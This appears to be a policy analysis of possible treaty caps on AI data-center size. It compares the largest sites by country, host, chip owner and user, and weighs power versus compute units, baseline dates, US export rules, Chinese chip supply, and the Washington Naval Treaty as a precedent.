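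The amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. At its 8-bit speed, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar threshold of about 750 H100s. Voice of America puts it at roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips, which would be consistent with a newer model a little over twice as fast as the H100. The threshold is tiny compared with the largest sites, at about a quarter of one percent of the better-supported estimate for the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia.

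The threshold covers "linked data centers" as well as single ones. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the term includes separate sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as one system. A facility cap could use a similar rule for an owner who splits a site in two, although inspectors would find it harder to detect a network link than to measure the distance between sites.

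Several other provisions extend the rule's reach:

- If a foreign data center starts renting chips it already has to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs BIS's authorisation.
- Data centers that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence, which puts the deadline at 17 February 2027.
- The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them.
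- If a data center refuses to identify its customers, Katten says, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show people. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that it doesn't extend to systems that incorporate generative models.

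The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a heightened risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. If an American company that reports monthly and a Malaysian company installed identical chips in neighbouring halls in Johor, only the Malaysian company's supplier would need a licence under this requirement.

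The rule seems to apply to Stargate UAE too. Under the July rule, the exemptions do not override part 744 of the regulations, which includes the new section. G42 can buy chips without a licence but would need one to rent substantial computing power to a Chinese developer.

The rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rentals. The requirement to license new shipments of chips looks easier to defend than control over what a foreign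 company does with chips it already has.

### Projects in Malaysia and Saudi Arabia

The developer DayOne has two large sites, Nusajaya and Kempas, in Epoch AI's coverage of Johor. DayOne is based in Singapore and began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data-center company. It develops the buildings and presumably runs them, but the owner and user of the chips at Nusajaya are unknown. A Chinese user is plausible because Chinese companies have rented capacity in the region, though that history is not evidence about this site.

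More information may come soon. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If a Chinese company does rent much of Nusajaya, the arrangement will need an American licence by 17 February or will have to change.

Saudi Arabia's best-known project was at an earlier stage when Humain and xAI announced it in November 2025. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, would develop a 500 MW data center with Nvidia chips, and the American developer xAI, now SpaceXAI, would use it, much like the division between G42 and OpenAI. The partners do not seem to have announced who would own the chips. That month the Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That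 many chips would fill well under a quarter of the site.

### The largest sites by host, owner and user

The recount below covers the thirteen operating sites compared by size in the previous section. Where a site's user is not known, we assume that its owner is the main user.

| Country | Largest site hosted (MW) | Largest site by chip owner (MW) | Largest site by user (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,246 | 1,246 | 1,246 |
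| Malaysia | 473 (240 well supported) | None known | None known |
| China | 221 | 221, or up to 473 if Nusajaya's chips are Chinese-owned | 221, or up to 473 if Nusajaya's user is Chinese |
| United Kingdom | 88 | None known | None known |
| Indonesia | 72 | None known | None known |
| Norway | 42 | None known | None known |
| Australia | 41 | 41 | Unclear |

The United States comes first in every column. Among the five largest sites, the owner and user are sometimes different companies, but they are always from the same country. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it, while Oracle owns the Abilene site and OpenAI uses it.

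Counting by owner also assigns the British, Indonesian and Norwegian sites to the United States, because their chips belong to Google, probably Oracle, and CoreWeave. This raises the US total from five sites to eight but adds less than 5 percent to its capacity, because the three sites are small. Britain, Indonesia and Norway each lose their only entry.

China's position depends heavily on who uses Nusajaya. If a Chinese company used all of it, China's total by user would rise from 560 MW to 1,033 MW, and from 236,000 H100e to 820,000. Even if only the well-supported part of the campus is running, the H100e total would more than double. China would also move from third to second by largest site.

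The UAE's rank could vary more than any other country's depending on whether sites are counted by host, owner or user. At 1,000 MW, Stargate UAE would put the country second by host, ahead of the 700 MW planned for China's largest site. The UAE would also be second by owner if G42 owns the chips and remains Emirati. By user, the whole cluster would count as American. A smaller site in New York already shows the reverse. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding it from 18 to 60 MW, and it is American by host but presumably Emirati by owner.

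## How the level, unit and date of a cap decide which countries it binds

On figures for late November 2026, a cap between 473 and 1,246 MW of IT power would bind at least one American site and no known site elsewhere. A cap below 473 MW would also bind Malaysia, one below 221 MW would add China, and one below 88 MW would add Britain. The order changes if the treaty measures computing instead of electricity, and a later baseline date would add countries that have no large site running today.

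### Four test caps

The table counts known operating sites above four possible caps, by host country. It uses IT power throughout.

| Cap | United States | Malaysia | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 MW | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 MW | At least 11 | 1 | 1 | None known |
| 100 MW | At least 14 | At least 1 | 3 | None known |

The last two American counts are minimums. The true number of American sites above 100 MW is probably much higher, since the 99 sites Epoch AI covers average 159 MW each and most are American.

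A fuller list supports the first two rows. A slightly earlier version of Epoch AI's summary covers 96 sites and ranks Nusajaya fifth in the world, so no other foreign site among the 96 was above 473 MW. Epoch AI has since added three sites, and its total has risen from 15.1 to 15.7 GW. Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus account for at least 500 MW of that increase, so the rest is too small to include a new foreign site above 500 MW, unless Epoch AI also cut its estimates for other sites.

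At 500 MW, Malaysia is the most likely exception. The estimate for its Nusajaya site is 27 MW below the cap, well within the margin of error, although the well-supported figure of 240 MW is far below the cap. At 200 MW, China is the doubtful case. Its Ulanqab site exceeds that level by about a tenth, so a small overestimate would mean that China has no site above the cap. Epoch AI's autumn revision put Horinger below 200 MW, but Epoch AI expects another building to bring it to 216 MW around 22 December.

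The 100 MW row is the least reliable. It includes Zhangbei only because Epoch AI assumes three upgraded buildings came into service in January 2026, and without them the site has 85 MW. China would still have two sites above the cap without Zhangbei. But whole countries could be missing from this row, because smaller foreign sites are the ones Epoch AI is most likely to have overlooked.

### What counts toward the megawatts

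A treaty that set the cap at 500 megawatts without specifying IT power would probably affect Malaysia too. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 times its IT power if a very large cloud company such as Google runs it, and 1.4 times otherwise. Even with the lower factor, all ten buildings at Nusajaya would together need about 570 MW.

Counting total power instead of IT power can also change which sites exceed a 100 MW cap. Google's British site has 88 MW of IT power but would need 106 MW in total. Oracle's site in Indonesia would need between 86 and 101 MW, depending on the overhead factor used. Counting total power would also disadvantage places with high cooling needs. Under a 500 MW limit on total power, a site with overheads of 20 percent could use 417 MW for computing, while one with overheads of 50 percent could use 333 MW.

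Some buildings on a campus may not run AI. Epoch AI leaves out the three oldest buildings at Nusajaya because reports describe the second phase as the first in the region to support large-scale AI computing. If those three have even 28 MW between them, the campus would exceed 500 MW under a treaty that counted every building.

The treaty would also have to define which buildings count as one site. In June, Epoch AI listed the Lake Mariner campus in New York as one site used by Anthropic and G42, and projected 470,000 H100e there by March 2027. In the September data that Globaia copied, the two buildings leased to G42's subsidiary Core42 are a separate site of 58 MW. Either choice is reasonable for a database, but grouping buildings by chip owner alone would create a serious loophole in a treaty, because a company could bring an oversized campus under the cap by selling half the chips.

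### Computing capacity per megawatt

A cap in megawatts allows very different amounts of computing, depending on the chips. The table shows each site's H100e per megawatt of IT power and applies that ratio to two caps, 500 MW and 500,000 H100e.

| Site | Country | H100e per MW | Computing allowed by a 500 MW cap (H100e) | Power allowed by a 500,000 H100e cap (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Waltham Cross | United Kingdom | 1,410 | 700,000 | 360 |
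| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | United States | 1,240 | 620,000 | 400 |
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 1,230 | 620,000 | 400 |
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,180 | 590,000 | 420 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | United States | 790 | 390,000 | 630 |
| VNET Ulanqab | China | 560 | 280,000 | 900 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 480 | 240,000 | 1,050 |
| Google Papillion, Nebraska | United States | 420 | 210,000 | 1,180 |
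| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | 190 | 95,000 | 2,640 |

Under the 500 MW cap, a site using the same chips as Colossus 2 could have about two and a half times the computing power of a site using the same chips as Horinger. China's disadvantage comes from the chips it can make or buy, and older American sites have the same disadvantage. Papillion, which Google filled with three earlier types of its TPU chips in 2023 and 2024, has less computing power per megawatt than Horinger.

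The 500,000 H100e cap instead allows every owner the same amount of computing but different amounts of power. A company with Horinger's chips could build a site of about 1,050 MW, more than any existing site except Colossus 2, while a company with Colossus 2's chips would reach the cap at around 420 MW. An inspector who looked only at cooling units and substations would think the Chinese site was far larger, and would need reliable evidence about its chips to see that it was legal.

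Changing the unit also changes which countries have sites above the cap:

- At a million H100e, the only sites above the cap are Colossus 2 and Abilene. New Carlisle, which is above 1,000 MW, has only 818,000 H100e.
- At 500,000, at least six American sites are above it, including Google's Pryor site in Oklahoma. Nusajaya is too, if its last four buildings are running.
- At 200,000, Malaysia has a site above the cap even on the well-supported figure, and China has none.
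- At 100,000, Ulanqab and Google's British site are both above it. Horinger and Zhangbei are below.

A cap of 100 MW would affect three Chinese sites and no British ones, while a cap of 100,000 H100e would affect one site in each country, even though the usual rule of thumb treats the two caps as equal.

A treaty could impose both limits, requiring each site to stay below 500 MW and below 500,000 H100e. Companies with the newest American chips would reach the computing limit first, at around 400 MW, while companies with Huawei's current chips would reach the power limit first, with about half as much computing. That gap in computing would still be smaller than under the power limit alone.

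#### How the ratio changes over time

The first two buildings at Nusajaya have about 680 H100e per megawatt, while the last four, which Epoch AI thinks are running newer Nvidia chips, have about 1,300. Microsoft's planned site at Narvik in Norway, with Nvidia's Rubin chips, would have almost 2,900. If owners may replace their chips, a 500 MW site could match Narvik's ratio and have around 1.4 million H100e, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has today.

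Computing per megawatt at Horinger is projected to fall instead. The building due there in February 2028 will use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI's projections imply that it will have about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with 480 at the campus now. That would lower the campus average to about 400. If both projections are right, a 500 MW cap in 2028 would allow about seven times as much computing with the best American chips as with Huawei's.

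H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, but memory and the links between chips also affect what a site can do. Nvidia's H20 has more memory than the H100, which helps in running finished models, so Zhangbei is probably more useful for that work than its 32,000 H100e suggests.

Zhangbei also shows how uncertain a computing figure can be. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's satellite explorer put the site's first three buildings at 66,000 H100e and 85 MW. Epoch AI now puts them at 16,000 H100e with the same power, probably because it has revised its view of which chips are inside. Although no chips had been removed, the projected figure for the full site fell from 130,000 H100e in June, above a cap of 100,000, to 32,000 by mid-July.

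### Published limits as test levels

Nobody seems to have published a proposed number for a facility cap, but the survey by Koopmanschap and Barten lists limits on processing speed that can serve as further tests, though none of them caps sites themselves. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit anything above 10^19 operations per second and require a licence above 10^17. Aguirre's figures are ten times higher, at 10^20 and 10^18. The draft by Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

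The survey does not give the number format for the speeds, which makes a difference of a factor of two. With the H100's 8-bit speed, the higher limit is:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100e

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second equals about 101,000 H100e at the H100's 16-bit speed. Horinger can perform an estimated 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is 60 percent above the limit if the limit applies to 8-bit operations. If it applies to 16-bit operations, and Huawei's chips run half as fast in that format, as the H100 does, Horinger is 20 percent below the limit.

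| Limit (operations per second) | H100e, if 8-bit | H100e, if 16-bit | Countries in the site table above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 50,500 | 101,000 | 8-bit: United States, Malaysia, China, United Kingdom, Indonesia and, barely, Norway. 16-bit: the first four |
| 10^19 | 5,050 | 10,100 | All seven |
| 10^18 | 505 | 1,010 | All seven |
| 10^17 | 51 | 101 | All seven |

These levels are far below the computing power of the largest sites. In 8-bit terms, Colossus 2 has about 29 times what the 10^20 limit allows and 290 times what the 10^19 limit allows. A treaty at 10^19 would require every country in the site table to dismantle or divide at least one site. This would spread the burden much more widely than a 500 MW cap, though the United States would still have by far the most to remove.

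A cap that low would also be harder to check. The 10^19 limit corresponds to a site of about 5 to 10 MW, while Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect data centers only above 10 MW. They cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They also cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, so inspectors would have to rule out hundreds of them before looking for smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that an owner could actively hide a site of up to 100,000 H100e, which is about the size of the 10^20 limit in 16-bit terms.

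### The baseline date

The baseline date gives companies a reason to build early only if the treaty's limits depend on what is already built. Under a fixed ceiling of 500 MW with no exemptions, a company that rushes to finish a 700 MW site gains nothing, because it will have to shut down 200 MW. It would benefit from finishing early under an exemption for existing sites, a national freeze, or a ceiling set at the size of the largest existing site.

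A wait of eighteen months would change the baseline considerably:

| Host | Largest site, 6 Nov 2026 (MW) | Expected, 31 Dec 2026 (MW) | Planned, mid-2028 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,037 | 1,246 | 2,263 |
| United Arab Emirates | None known to be running | 200 | 1,000 (announced) |
| China | 221 | 221 or more | 700 |
| Malaysia | 473 (240 well supported) | 473 | 473 or more |

On the latest of these dates, a 500 MW cap would affect China and the UAE as well as the United States. Portugal would probably join the countries above 100 MW. In its June data, Epoch AI projects 470,000 H100e by September 2027 at Sines, where the cloud company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. The site would need about 160 MW even if its chips were as efficient as Narvik's.

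Moving a treaty's baseline date by a few months could change how much power Ulanqab is allowed. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 700 MW between September 2027 and early 2028. If a treaty capped sites at 500 MW but exempted hardware already running on the baseline date, a baseline in the summer of 2027 would limit Ulanqab to 500 MW, while one in the summer of 2028 would let it keep all 700 MW.

#### Three possible dates

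The date of entry into force gives owners the most time to finish building. States usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it, and a government with a half-built site could delay ratification until the site was finished. A treaty can enter into force long after it is signed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974 and set its limit to apply from 31 March 1976, but did not bring the treaty into force until 1990.

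If the record for power at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, the pace that Epoch AI reports, and the treaty sets its ceiling at the largest existing site, a delay of a year would raise the ceiling to:

1,246 MW × 2^(12/10) ≈ 2,860 MW

At that rate the first month alone adds about 90 MW, slightly more than the whole of Google's British site.

This is probably too high for late 2027. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in 2027 and Fairwater Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW only in 2028, so a ceiling between those two figures seems more likely. Projects can also fall behind schedule. In June, Epoch AI expected a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November, which would have made it the third largest in the world by computing power, but it was not in the top five at the end of November.

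Announcing a future baseline could speed up construction. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a baseline two years away would leave time to build one from scratch. A shorter delay would mainly help owners whose buildings are already up. At Horinger, going from 170 MW to 216 MW takes only about three months of installing servers.

Setting the baseline at the date of signature would shorten the race to build, and inspectors could visit the sites at that time. But negotiations rarely stay secret for long, so owners could use the time during the talks to finish what they could.

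If the treaty used a past date, nobody could build in response to it. But it would be hard to prove what was running on that date, as Epoch AI showed when it changed its mind about one of Horinger's buildings. Inspectors who arrived in 2027 could not settle such a question by looking at the building. They would need electricity bills, chip delivery records and the owner's logs, and the owner would have a strong interest in showing that the building had opened by that date.

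## Whether a cap near today's largest sites preserves national advantages

A national freeze would preserve the American lead by holding every country at its present capacity. A uniform ceiling would end the lead in site size once another country built up to the ceiling, though the United States could stay well ahead in total computing capacity. An existing-site exemption would leave a few American sites larger than any site another country could ever build. For the next few years, China's shortage of AI chips probably matters more than which of these rules a treaty adopts.

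### The three designs applied to eight sites

According to Epoch AI's figures for 30 November 2026, the five largest American sites together have 4,419 MW of IT power and 4.85 million H100e. The three known Chinese sites together have 560 MW and 0.24 million H100e. The table shows what each design would allow if nobody built any other sites and each country filled its allowance with its current mix of chips. The exemption design uses a lower cap than the ceiling design because no existing site would need an exemption at 1,300 MW.

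| | Today | National freeze | Uniform ceiling of 1,300 MW | Existing-site exemption, cap of 500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five American sites (MW) | 4,419 | 4,419 | 6,500 | 4,419 |
| Three Chinese sites (MW) | 560 | 560 | 3,900 | 1,500 |
| Ratio in power | 7.9 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Ratio in computing | 21 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| Ratio of largest sites, by power | 5.6 to 1 | Up to 7.9 to 1, if each country merged its sites | 1 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

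The starting ratios will soon be out of date. If Huawei's next building at Horinger opens around 22 December, as Epoch AI expects, the Chinese total will rise to 606 MW and 259,000 H100e. A freeze on that date would fix the ratios at 7.3 to 1 in power and 19 to 1 in computing.

A real freeze would also apply to whole countries, and most computing is outside these eight sites. The national shares that Tao cites give a ratio of slightly under 5 to 1, so the 21 to 1 figure probably overstates the advantage a freeze would make permanent.

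### What a freeze would hold in place

A freeze in megawatts would preserve the ratio in power but not in computing. If the American owners refilled their five sites with chips as efficient as those planned for Microsoft's site at Narvik, at almost 2,900 H100e per megawatt, they would have about 12.7 million H100e without using more power. If Alibaba replaced the slow H20 chips at Zhangbei with chips like those at Ulanqab, the three Chinese sites would have about 300,000 H100e. The ratio would then be above 40 to 1, twice what it was when the freeze began. A freeze in H100e would prevent this, and owners who installed better chips would use less electricity.

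A freeze could also stop the American lead from growing. In a report on Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that the company will produce chips worth 880,000 H100e in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 23 million, a ratio of 26 to 1. The ratio between existing American and Chinese stocks is much smaller, at 4.7 to 1 based on the shares that Tao cites. If the world total is the 32 million H100e derived earlier, and if 70 percent of Nvidia's chips went to the United States and all of Huawei's stayed in China, one year's production at these rates would raise the ratio of stocks to about 6.8 to 1. This rough calculation leaves out other chipmakers in both countries and Chinese imports, so the true change could be larger or smaller. But a freeze might well leave China better off, relative to the United States, than a few more years without a treaty.

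The lead in hardware is also much bigger than the lead in models. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. A freeze would not stop that company from closing the rest of the gap with better algorithms.

### Why the United States could stay ahead under a uniform ceiling

Under a ceiling of 1,300 MW per site, the five American sites could add 2,081 MW and the three Chinese sites 3,340 MW. If they all reached the ceiling, the American sites would have 1.7 times the total capacity of the Chinese sites, only because there are five American sites and three Chinese ones. Either country could change that ratio by building another site.

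The ceiling would interfere with American plans. All five of the largest planned sites that Epoch AI tracks would exceed it, by a combined 2,601 MW, while no Chinese site in its data would. Under the ceiling, the largest American site would have about 1.9 times the power of the largest known Chinese one by 2028, compared with 3.2 times without a treaty. Judged by site size alone, the claim that a cap near existing sites preserves national advantages is therefore wrong for this design.

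The developers could still put those 2,601 MW into two extra sites built to the ceiling. A uniform ceiling would also let American companies enlarge their smaller sites and build as many new ones as they could afford.

American owners also have better chips. At the doubling times that Epoch AI reports for the largest site, ten months for power and seven for computing, computing per megawatt doubles about every 23 months:

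1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/10) ≈ 23 months

The ceiling would stop growth in the largest sites' power almost at once, because Colossus 2 is 54 MW below it. But computing at the largest American sites could keep doubling about every two years as their owners replaced the chips. A 1,300 MW site would have about 3.7 million H100e with Narvik's chips and about 720,000 with Ulanqab's.

#### Linked sites

A developer can also train one model at several sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data center, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin. In the simplest method, each site works on different training examples, and the sites combine their changes to the model after every step.

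Linked sites would have to exchange a large but manageable amount of data. For a model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, a site would have to send about 16 terabits per training step. A link of 10 terabits per second would take 1.6 seconds. If a step took 20 seconds and the sites did no computing while they exchanged data, they would lose about 7 percent of their time. These numbers are illustrative, but real training runs use methods that reduce the delay, so two linked sites of 1,300 MW each could plausibly do most of the work of one 2,600 MW site. Unless the treaty restricted links, as the new American export rule does by counting "linked data centers" together, the ceiling would restrict companies with several large sites much less than companies with one. Most companies with several large sites are American.

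#### Money

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, who argues for keeping American export controls, writes that US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. He cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Ulanqab's 221 MW cost $8.4 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. At that price, adding the 3,340 MW left under the cap would cost about $127 billion.

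However, McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they cannot get enough chips. If he is right, ending the shortage would narrow the gap in spending.

### What an exemption would be worth

With a cap of 500 MW and an exemption for existing sites, the five American sites would keep the 1,919 MW they have above the cap, and nobody could build a sixth site above it. The builders of Stargate UAE would have to stop at half the planned size, unless the baseline counted sites under construction. Some American companies would lose too. Google, for example, has no known site above 500 MW, so it could never match the size of Meta's or Microsoft's largest sites.

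The size of this privilege depends on how far the cap is below the largest sites. Under a cap of 1,000 MW, only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle would need an exemption, and a new site elsewhere could have 80 percent of Colossus 2's power. Under a cap of 500 MW, a new site could have 40 percent. Exempting existing sites therefore preserves only a small advantage if the cap is near today's largest sites, but a much lower cap would make the exempt sites very valuable.

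If the treaty measured sites in megawatts and let owners replace their chips, exempt sites could keep their advantage after their current chips were gone. With Narvik's chips, Colossus 2 would have about 3.6 million H100e. A training run that took a month there would take about 13 months at a new 500 MW site with Ulanqab's chips. Negotiators could limit the advantage by ending each exemption on a fixed date or when the owner replaced the chips.

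Linking sites would also reduce the value of an exemption. If a company could link three new 500 MW sites, it would have more power than Colossus 2 without any site above the cap. The exempt sites would keep their full advantage only if the treaty also stopped other owners from linking smaller ones.

### Whether chips or permission would hold China back

China does not seem to lack land, buildings or electricity. McGuire thinks it matches or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. According to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), the AI developers DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centers of a gigawatt or more in northern China. Neither project is among the three Chinese sites compared here, and the article does not establish when the developers will have enough chips to fill the data centers.

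#### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production at 1.5 million chips. Most are Ascend 950s, which have about half the H100's 8-bit speed, and about 430,000 are the older, faster 910C. Epoch AI's data on Ulanqab and Horinger imply that a 910C needs about 1.4 kW of IT power and a 950 about 1.8 kW, including surrounding equipment, so the year's output would need roughly 2,500 MW. At that rate, Huawei would take about 16 months to fill the 3,340 MW open to the three Chinese sites under the ceiling, if it supplied nobody else.

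It may be unable to sustain even that rate. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM, while 750,000 use another, slower type of memory.

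Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100e a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied would raise that to about 11 percent, but Epoch AI considers this implausible. The outlook for 2030 is less certain. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year, enough to match at least eight sites like Colossus 2. By then, a cap might restrict China more than its chip supply does.

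Sources generally agree that supply is short. McGuire's two scenarios for Huawei's 2026 production are one million and two million chips, and Epoch AI's figure falls between them. World Journal's *華為： AI晶片供需平衡 恐要等到2029年* reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, says the supply of Ascend chips falls far short of Chinese demand. He says global supply and demand may not balance until 2029, and possibly later in China.

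Still, Huawei isn't China's only supplier. *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*, an article in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, reports that Huawei had 28 percent of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026, with 572,000 chips, and Nvidia had 34 percent, with 678,000. Those shares would leave nearly 800,000 chips from other companies. The origin of the figures is unclear, and Xu believes that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China. But if the figures are even roughly right, an estimate based on Huawei alone is too low for China.

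New chip models may help. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. McGuire had not expected the 960 until the last quarter. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, which would bring the 960 close to the H100. But launch dates are a poor guide to production volume, and Xu expects mass production of the earlier 950DT to begin only around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

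These comparisons also overstate the performance of Chinese chips. McGuire reports that DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C was 60 percent as fast as an H100 in practice, while its specifications suggest 76 percent. Software is another obstacle. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Chinese developers trained over 90 percent of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

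#### Permitted Nvidia sales

China could narrow the gap much faster with chips that the United States has already approved for export. In January 2026 Washington began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, including that shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 percent of the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

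Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products and had left them out of its sales forecast (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

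Beijing had been limiting the imports as well. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

Those 600,000 chips are equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. If they all went to one new site, it would have somewhat less computing than Fairwater Atlanta, and the ratio between the American and Chinese sites would fall from 21:1 to about 6:1. China's position therefore depends a great deal on an American export licence and a Chinese import approval, and a facility cap would change neither.

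McGuire considered a larger case, in which Nvidia sold three million H200s to China in 2026 and four companies shared them equally. Each could have built a site of 750,000 chips, almost three times the size of the world's largest at the time. By the end of November 2026, a site that size would have ranked behind five American sites.

#### When a ceiling would bind before chips did

A cap in megawatts would block one way for China to catch up. Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them, and plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year. At Ulanqab's ratio of computing to power, a site would need about 2,650 MW to match Colossus 2's present 1.475 million H100e. A 1,300 MW cap would limit the largest Chinese site to about half of Colossus 2's computing, however many chips Huawei made. China could no longer use its advantage in electricity to offset American companies'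 better chips.

If the ceiling were instead 1.5 million H100e, a Chinese company could build the 2,650 MW site, but filling it would still take the equivalent of 20 months of Huawei's production.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The closest historical case is the treaty that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in Washington in February 1922. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had opened the conference by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and base their limits on existing strength. They agreed on these totals:

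| Country | Capital-ship tonnage | Share of the American total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

The treaty had elements of all three designs. Besides the national totals, Article V set a uniform ceiling of 35,000 tons on any new capital ship. Britain kept the battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, and no other signatory could build a capital ship of that size while the treaty lasted.

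Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total. Its naval planners believed that this would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and that 60 percent would not. The Japanese delegation also objected to the way Hughes counted ships under construction. Their sharpest dispute was over the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed as unfinished on the baseline date and wanted Japan to scrap. The Japanese replied that the navy had commissioned it in October 1921, a few weeks before the conference. Japan kept *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship. To restore the balance, the United States completed two battleships that Hughes had offered to scrap, and Britain received permission to build two new ones.

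Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a promise about bases. In Article XIX the United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain accepted the same restriction in Hong Kong, as did Japan on several of its own islands. Without stronger bases, an American or British fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, so the promise gave Japan some of the security it had wanted from a higher ratio. Hughes could hold out for 60 percent because American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also believed that his country could not afford a building race against the United States. He thought 60 percent was better than what Japan would have had without a treaty, and China might consider the same argument for a freeze now.

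Navies then competed in ships for which the treaty set no national totals. It limited each cruiser only to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and navies built cruisers to exactly those limits. A conference in Geneva failed to restrict cruiser numbers in 1927. The London Naval Treaty restricted them in 1930, and allowed Japan about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. Owners of AI sites could respond to a facility cap similarly, by building more sites just below the limit.

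Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. In talks that began in 1934, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", a single maximum tonnage for the leading navies, and the United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Within a year, Japan had begun building *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

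A freeze on AI sites would in some ways be harder to agree on than the naval treaty. Japan resented being limited to 60 percent of American tonnage, but a freeze on the eight sites would give China only 13 percent as much power as the United States and 5 percent as much computing. Even on the estimates of national totals, China would have only about 21 percent of the American total. Battleships also changed slowly. The treaty assumed that each would serve for 20 years, so tonnage remained a fair measure of strength for some time, but a limit in megawatts could stop reflecting computing capacity within one or two generations of chips.

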